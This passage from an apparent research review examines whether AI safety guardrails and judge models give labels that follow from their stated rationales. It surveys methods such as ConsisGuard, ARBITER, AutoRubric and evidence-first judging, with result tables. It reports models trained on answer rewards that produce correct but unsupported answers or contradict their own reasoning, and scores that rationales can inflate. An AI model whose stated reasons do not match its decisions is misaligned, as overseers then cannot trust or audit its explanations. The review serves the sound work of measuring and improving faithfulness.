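| Counterfactual edit test | Words or concepts in the input | Labels and rationales | The rationale accounts for the edits tried | Causes that no edit touched |
| Simulatability | What an observer sees | Labels, rationales and an observer | The rationale helps to predict labels | Whether the model used those reasons |
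| CC-SHAP | Hides parts of the input | Token probabilities | The label and rationale draw on similar parts of the input | Whether they share a computation |
| Unlearning test | The model's weights | Weights | The label relied on knowledge stated in the chain | Omitted causes and side effects of the unlearning |
| Activation patching | Internal states | Internal states | Similar internal causes lie behind the label and explanation | Whether that similarity makes the explanation accurate |
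| Consistency check | Nothing | Transcript | The label follows from the text | What caused the label |
| Human or model judgement of faithfulness | Nothing | Transcript | The text has no visible sign of unfaithfulness | Causes that leave no sign in the text |

A guardrail that relies on the "trusted user" tag could fail a hint test and pass a corruption test without contradiction. Disagreement between two measures is a problem only when both are meant to capture the same property.

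### What a published figure should state

Young recommends that researchers publish their detector's full prompt, apply at least two detectors and report the range of results. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since running Sonnet on all 10,276 chains cost $48.99. The other results suggest several more details that a reader needs before comparing two figures:

- the property measured, such as mention of a hint, dependence on the chain or support for the label
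- the model version and settings, the questions, and the exact wording of any hint or edit
- which cases count, since a rate among answers that a hint changed is not comparable with a rate among all answers
- how often labels change when researchers rerun the model without any intervention
- which text the detector read, whether the hidden chain, the visible explanation or both
- whether the score counts changed labels or measures changes in probability
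- the score that guessing would produce
- how well the detector matches human readers or planted cases, with separate error rates for faithful and unfaithful rationales

An adequate report for a guardrail might read as follows, with invented numbers. Adding a "trusted user" tag to 2,000 prompts changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe" on 240 of them, while rerunning the prompts without the tag changed the label on 15. A keyword search found mentions of the tag in 96 (40%) of the 240 chains of thought, and a grading model classified 60 (25%) as giving the tag as a reason. Human readers checked 100 chains and found that 20 gave the tag as a reason. The grading model identified 18 of those 20 and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 80.

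## Can training or procedure make the label follow from the reasoning?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training that rewarded only correct final answers raised mention rates up to a point. But this kind of training rewards a correct label whether or not the stated reasons support it.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, trained four small models to decide whether an image persuasively conveys a message. For the message "Do not place flammable items near the gas stove", a model trained with rewards for correct labels wrote that the image conveyed the hazard effectively, then answered "No", which was correct. In the setting the researchers examined, the label contradicted the rationale in 21 outputs, and 17 of those labels were correct.

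That is 81%, while the models trained this way had an overall balanced accuracy of 53% to 72%. The sample is small, but it suggests that training improved the labels without improving some of the rationales. This version of the training adjusted the model only on its answer, so it affected the rationale only indirectly. The label followed from the rationale in 91.8% of outputs after training, compared with 90.3% before, so contradictions did not become more common overall.

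Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, found a larger effect when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems with images. They measured ordinary accuracy and a "strict accuracy", which counts a correct answer only if a grading model finds that the reasoning leads to it. The last column is the share of correct answers that fail this check:

| Training | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Correct but unsupported |
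|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.04 | 45.24 | 7.7% |
| Reward for the answer | 53.75 | 47.06 | 12.4% |
| Reward for the answer and a general grade of the reasoning | 53.11 | 49.43 | 6.9% |
| Reward for the answer and specific steps | 55.26 | 53.24 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by 4.7 points, but 2.9 of those points came from an increase in correct answers that the reasoning did not support. Contradictions also became more frequent as training continued.

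### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

AutoRubric, the method in the last row, rewards a response for including steps that successful solutions have in common:

1. Have the model attempt each problem eight times, and keep the attempts with the correct answer.
2. If more than three are correct, have another model list the steps they share. These become the checkpoints for that problem.
3. During training, have a grading model count how many checkpoints each new response meets.
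4. Combine this with the reward for the answer.

reward = λ × answer + (1 − λ) × checkpoints met ÷ all checkpoints

Here the answer counts as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and λ sets the balance between the answer and the reasoning. With λ at 0.5, a correct answer whose reasoning meets two of four checkpoints scores 0.75, while a wrong answer whose reasoning meets all four scores 0.5.

This reward does not include strict accuracy, so the improvement carried over to a measure not used in training. But the reward and strict accuracy are closely related. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the last checkpoint is the calculation of the final answer, and a response that meets it will usually reach the answer it states.

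The method may work less well for classification. A model rarely reaches the right number in a geometry problem by luck, so steps that recur in correct solutions are probably useful. But with two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", a guess is right half the time, so the recurring steps may only be the model's habits. The problem already appears on WeMath, a mostly multiple-choice benchmark. Two models trained by other groups lost 7.8 points there when the researchers excluded unsupported answers, which they attribute to lucky guessing.

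### How ConsisGuard scores and trains a guardrail

A guardrail model has to apply a safety policy as well as reach a label, so its rationale can fail in more than one place. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, have a grading model give two scores, each with a maximum of 10. Policy grounding measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly to the input. Decision entailment measures whether the label follows from the rationale. A weighted sum combines them:

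consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

Suppose a guardrail correctly explains that the policy on violence does not cover closing a computer program, then labels a question about killing a process "unsafe". It might score 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment, which average 6 with equal weights. A mediocre rationale that scores 6 on both also averages 6. The average can therefore hide a direct contradiction between the rationale and the label, which a minimum for each score would catch.

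Wang and colleagues use the term *over-enforcement* for cases where a guardrail blocks a request that its rationale describes as acceptable, which leads to needless refusals. In *under-enforcement*, the rationale identifies a harm but the label is "safe", so harmful content gets through.

To reduce both, they train the guardrail in two stages. The first uses filtered examples:

1. Give DeepSeek-R1 the policy, an input and the correct label, and have it write a rationale.
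2. Score each example for consistency and discard those below a threshold.
3. Train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B, to write the rationale and then the label.

The second stage works on the model's internal activity. The researchers look for the attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, that most affect the rationale, and those that most affect the label. They add up the average activity of each group to get one vector for the rationale and one for the label. They also calculate both vectors from examples with high consistency scores and use them as fixed targets. If e_R is the difference between the rationale vector and its target, and e_Y the same difference for the label, training tries to reduce this penalty:

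penalty = |e_R|² + |e_Y|² + η |e_Y − e_R|²

The last term, weighted by η, is zero when both vectors miss their targets by the same amount in the same direction. Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as preserving the link between deliberation and decision, but it compares average activity with fixed targets and does not check whether a particular label follows from a particular rationale. A guardrail could match both targets and still choose its label from the input alone.

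These are the results for the 7B model, averaged over five benchmarks of user prompts and five of chatbot responses:

| Training | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.94 | 8.02 | 68.05 | 8.42 |
| Internal alignment without the filtered examples | 75.90 | 9.13 | 77.85 | 9.30 |
| Filtered examples only | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
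| Both | 81.58 | 9.39 | 81.65 | 9.41 |

Adding the internal alignment to the filtered examples raised F1 by less than a point. The full method also beat GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier reasoning guardrail, by less than a point (80.82 on prompts and 81.22 on responses). The scores have no error ranges, so differences this small may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also report that aligning randomly chosen heads or the model's last layer helped less, which is some evidence that their choice of heads mattered.

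Higher F1 does not show that the label depends on the rationale, since Na's guardrail scored almost the same with and without a reasoning chain. A direct test, which Wang and colleagues did not run, would replace ConsisGuard's rationale with one supporting the opposite label and check whether the label changes.

### What a consistency score of 9.65 means

The same study also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. On prompts, the DPO model scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58). It also had higher consistency and lower F1 than ConsisGuard on responses.

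This result is possible because a wrong label can follow from a wrong rationale. Wang and colleagues consider DPO's improvement superficial because it brings the internal vectors less close to their targets than ConsisGuard does. But ConsisGuard trains on those vectors directly, which gives it an advantage on that measure.

The difference in consistency may also be too small to interpret. The untrained 7B model scores 8.02 on prompts in one of the paper's tables and 8.39 in another, with the same F1 in both. That gap of 0.37 is larger than DPO's lead of 0.29.

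Decision entailment is supposed to measure whether the label follows from the rationale, but the grading model is also instructed to deduct two points for each type of harm the rationale misses. To avoid deductions, a rationale for the label "unharmful" has to rule out every possible harm. "A process is a running program, and closing one harms nobody" is a good reason to call the question safe, yet it could lose points for not discussing privacy or fraud. A model can therefore raise its score by writing more thorough rationales, even if its labels already followed from the shorter ones.

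An average can also hide the cases that matter most. A guardrail would average about 9.4 if every output scored 9.4, or if 95% scored 9.8 and 5% were flat contradictions scoring 2. Wang and colleagues plot under-enforcement and over-enforcement separately, and report that ConsisGuard reduces both. These separate results are more useful to an auditor than the average, although they rely on the same kind of grading.

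The researchers used the consistency score both to select the training examples and to measure the result, so the trained model may have learned whatever features the grading model scores highly, including irrelevant ones. The researchers acknowledge that the scores may inherit the grading model's biases, and they recommend broader checks by people and by several grading models.

### Arguing for both labels before choosing

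DeepSeek-R1 had the correct label when it wrote ConsisGuard's training rationales, so it had no need to consider the alternative. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* presents ARBITER, a guardrail that writes a case for each label first. For the killed-process question, its output might proceed as follows:

1. Safe reading: the user wants to close a frozen program.
2. Unsafe reading: the user wants to hurt someone.
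3. Deliberation: "process" and "won't stop" fit the computing reading better.
4. Winner: safe.
5. Final label: safe.

If the final label is "unsafe", ARBITER also lists the words in the prompt that it treats as evidence. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes its own training examples without seeing the correct labels. Each reading is limited to 24 tokens and the deliberation to 40.

Two annotators independently read 200 outputs, half for safe prompts and half for unsafe ones. The final label agreed with the stated winner in 99.5% of the outputs but with the deliberation in only about 85%, so the mismatch arises mostly between the deliberation and the choice of winner.

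The deliberation favoured the correct label about 80% of the time. Judging by ARBITER's error rates on the full test set, its labels would be right about 86% of the time on an evenly balanced sample. If the 200 outputs were typical, the labels were right more often than the deliberation was. As in the persuasion study, the model seems to have learned to give a label its reasoning didn't support when that reasoning was wrong.

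The training procedure may encourage labels that contradict the reasoning. The base model's deliberation sometimes favours the wrong reading, but the training example always gives the correct label. When the two conflict, the example teaches the guardrail to argue for one label and output the other. An additional training term pushes the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards the correct reading, but its weight is 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the label. A filter for decision entailment, like ConsisGuard's, could remove the contradictory examples.

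It is also unclear how much the two readings improve the labels. The researchers changed the usual training objective so that the few tokens of the label would not count for less than the many tokens of reasoning. These are the F1 scores after training and testing on AEGIS2.0, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts:

| Reasoning | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.94 | not tested |
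| One line of reasoning | 83.63 | 86.77 |
| Two opposed readings | 77.83 | 87.09 |

With ordinary training, the two readings made the guardrail worse. Most of the improvement came from the reweighting, and the table has no reweighted model that does not reason, so it cannot show whether reasoning contributed at all. However, when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, two readings beat one line of reasoning in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 4.2 points.

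A version of ARBITER trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The reasoning slowed it to 0.66 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.07 for a guardrail that outputs only a label.

### Labels that follow from a false description

A label can follow from a rationale that misdescribes the input. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in guardrails for memes, where a rationale may mention a gesture or an object that isn't in the picture. The paper's visual evidence score is the share of the rationale's visual claims that the image supports.

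They also look for mistaken explanations of why a meme is harmful or harmless, even when the description of the image is accurate. Their safety attribution score is 1 minus the average rate of three errors:

- Over-flagging: the guardrail labels a harmless meme as harmful, and its rationale names a harm.
- Under-flagging: the guardrail labels a harmful meme as harmless, and its rationale finds no harm.
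- Misattribution: the guardrail correctly labels a meme as harmful but gives the wrong reason, such as the wrong target.

This score does not measure whether the rationale supports the label. In over-flagging and under-flagging, the wrong label agrees with the rationale. If the rationale finds no harm in a harmless meme but the guardrail labels it "harmful", the formula does not count an error. A guardrail that contradicts its own reasoning could therefore score better than one whose wrong labels match its reasoning.

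The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a method they call TCG-RL. The guardrail can crop, resize or rotate the image while it reasons. A separate model writes a rationale without these tools, and the guardrail gains a reward if its own rationale has a clearly higher share of supported claims, or a penalty if the share is clearly lower. Other rewards cover the correct label, the format and the grounding of the rationale. Each cell gives accuracy, then the visual evidence score, then the safety attribution score:

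| Dataset | Before training | Standard reinforcement learning | TCG-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 66.4 / 73.3 / 80.7 | 74.0 / 71.2 / 80.6 | 78.0 / 94.5 / 82.7 |
| Harm-P | 56.9 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 61.4 / 74.8 / 69.4 | 65.3 / 97.0 / 76.8 |
| MAMI | 71.4 / 81.4 / 75.9 | 76.6 / 79.9 / 75.9 | 77.3 / 97.8 / 86.0 |
| PrideMM | 60.2 / 75.7 / 72.7 | 69.6 / 75.6 / 72.4 | 76.8 / 95.8 / 78.5 |

Standard reinforcement learning raised label accuracy by 4.5 to 9.4 points, but the visual evidence score, which measures how accurate the descriptions are, fell slightly on every dataset.

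TCG-RL raised the visual evidence score by 16 to 21 points, but its training rewards that score directly. Gains were uneven outside the rewarded measure, where the safety attribution score, which is not part of the comparison with the tool-free rationale, rose by 0.2 to 10.1 points.

A guardrail can also raise its visual evidence score by making fewer claims. A rationale with eight supported claims out of ten scores 80%, while one with only four claims, all obvious and supported, scores 100% even if it omits the detail that makes the meme harmful. Wang and colleagues found that TCG-RL's rationales were more concise, which they count as an advantage. They would need to check whether the rationales still mention the relevant details to know how much of the gain comes from more accurate image recognition.

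### Making a judge model write its evidence first

Changing the procedure is cheaper than training, because it needs only a different prompt. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried this with five judge models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that compared summaries of a document. In most of their tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same language model, so the correct verdict was a tie. The researchers kept the texts the same and changed only the labels attached to them:

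- no labels
- labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarising program
- the same labels swapped
- a credible-looking badge that carried no information
- swapped labels, followed by a correction

Their remedy, "proof before preference", has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes a passage to support each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
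2. The notes are final. Using only the notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. It adds up the scores, ranks the summaries and justifies the ranking from the notes.

The researchers compared this with a prompt that asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, and with one that told the judge to consider the four criteria. They also padded one summary with repetitive text to see whether the judge would prefer it. The ranges cover the five models:

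| Result | Verdict and explanation | Criteria prompt | Proof before preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal summaries judged a tie, without labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdict changed after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift in verdicts towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that reflected the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

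Proof before preference did best on every row. The criteria prompt made judges more vulnerable to padding than no criteria did, perhaps because they treated the extra length as completeness. However, the printed version of the criteria prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed that order, some of the advantage of proof before preference may come simply from writing reasons first.

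The high reversal rates also need careful interpretation. With the plain prompt, the judges hardly moved towards the swapped labels when first shown them, so a fixed preference for one label cannot easily explain why they later changed so many verdicts. A correction may itself prompt a model to change its verdict.

A cue can still influence the notes even if they are final. The printed prompt shows the labels while the judge writes its notes, so a judge that favours language models could write more favourable notes about the summary labelled as a language model's. Hiding the labels is a simpler solution, but it would not help with padding, because padding is part of the text.

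The judge also still has both summaries in its context when it scores the notes, and the only safeguard is an instruction to ignore them. A stricter procedure would pass the notes to a separate model that is not given the summaries, as in Camburu and colleagues' two-network design.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces more ties, that they tested it only on summaries, and that they report no confidence intervals. Ties were correct for the equal pairs, but a judge that often declares ties would be less useful when one summary is better.

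Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested a related procedure in which the judge writes its own criteria before it compares answers. They asked each judge about every pair of answers twice, in both orders, and measured how often the verdict depended on the order:

instability = pairs with an inconsistent verdict ÷ all pairs

The instability score is the share of answer pairs judged inconsistently. Six answers make 15 pairs, so three inconsistent pairs give 0.20. Writing criteria before judging reduced instability by 16.1%, which would lower a score of 0.25 to about 0.21. Giving the judges more room to reason helped only slightly. Feng and colleagues think that without written criteria, judges apply different standards to different pairs, which they call "situational preference".

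GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges at the time, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Newer models may do better. Consistent verdicts are only indirect evidence about reasoning, because a judge could prefer the same answer every time and still give reasons that do not support it.

### Do the gains appear on other measures?

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between a property that training taught directly and one it did not. Besides rewarding correct labels, they trained the four models on complete rationales. Larger models wrote these rationales after being shown the correct label, using seven prompts, some of which asked for evidence on both sides. The trained models' labels were about as accurate as those of models trained to output only a label.

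The researchers measured whether the label followed from the rationale, whether the image supported the rationale, and whether the label relied on the evidence the rationale cited. In the third test, GPT-5 wrote an instruction to weaken the cited evidence, and an image editor carried it out. The model passed if it became less confident in its original label. If a rationale cited a colourful figure on an exercise ball, the editor might replace the figure with an ordinary person.

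An image edit can lower a model's confidence for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also made random edits and visible edits that were irrelevant to the message. These are averages over the four models:

| Measure | Before training | Reward for the label | Training on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label follows from the rationale | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Image supports the rationale | 61.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
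| Confidence falls after an edit to the cited evidence | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |
| Confidence falls after a random edit | 53.4% | 37.7% | 47.3% |
| Confidence falls after an irrelevant edit | 54.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The first row is good evidence that training can make labels follow from rationales. The grading model's judgments on this question matched those of human annotators almost perfectly, and the test messages were not in the training data. Nearly all of the rationales in the training examples support their labels, so the examples demonstrate this property more directly than any other.

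As support improved, the labels became less sensitive to edits of the cited evidence (third row), but they also became less sensitive to edits unrelated to the rationale. Lee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and suggest that the training rationales mixed important details with unimportant ones. However, the gap in sensitivity between edits of the cited evidence and random edits fell only from 21.7 to 18.4 points, and the gap with irrelevant edits fell only from 20.7 to 19.0. The four models also differed. Sensitivity to the cited evidence rose from 63.4% to 69.3% for Gemma and fell from 79.5% to 57.2% for LLaVA. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore weak, but there is no sign that better support made the labels rely more on the cited evidence.

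Training that directly targets faithfulness measures has carried over more often, though with exceptions, as Sun, Wang and colleagues found with corruption tests and the unlearning test.

Better rationales may also make errors harder to notice. Lee and colleagues counted a rationale as valid if the image supported it and the label followed from it. These are the shares of valid rationales among correct and incorrect labels:

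| Model | Correct labels, before | Incorrect labels, before | Correct labels, after | Incorrect labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66% | 65% | 82% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 71% | 58% | 72% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45% | 40% | 80% | 81% |

Before training, an invalid rationale from Phi was a weak warning that the label might be wrong. After training, all three models gave valid rationales about as often for wrong labels as for right ones. So someone who checks one of these rationales against the image and finds that it supports the label learns almost nothing about whether the label is correct.
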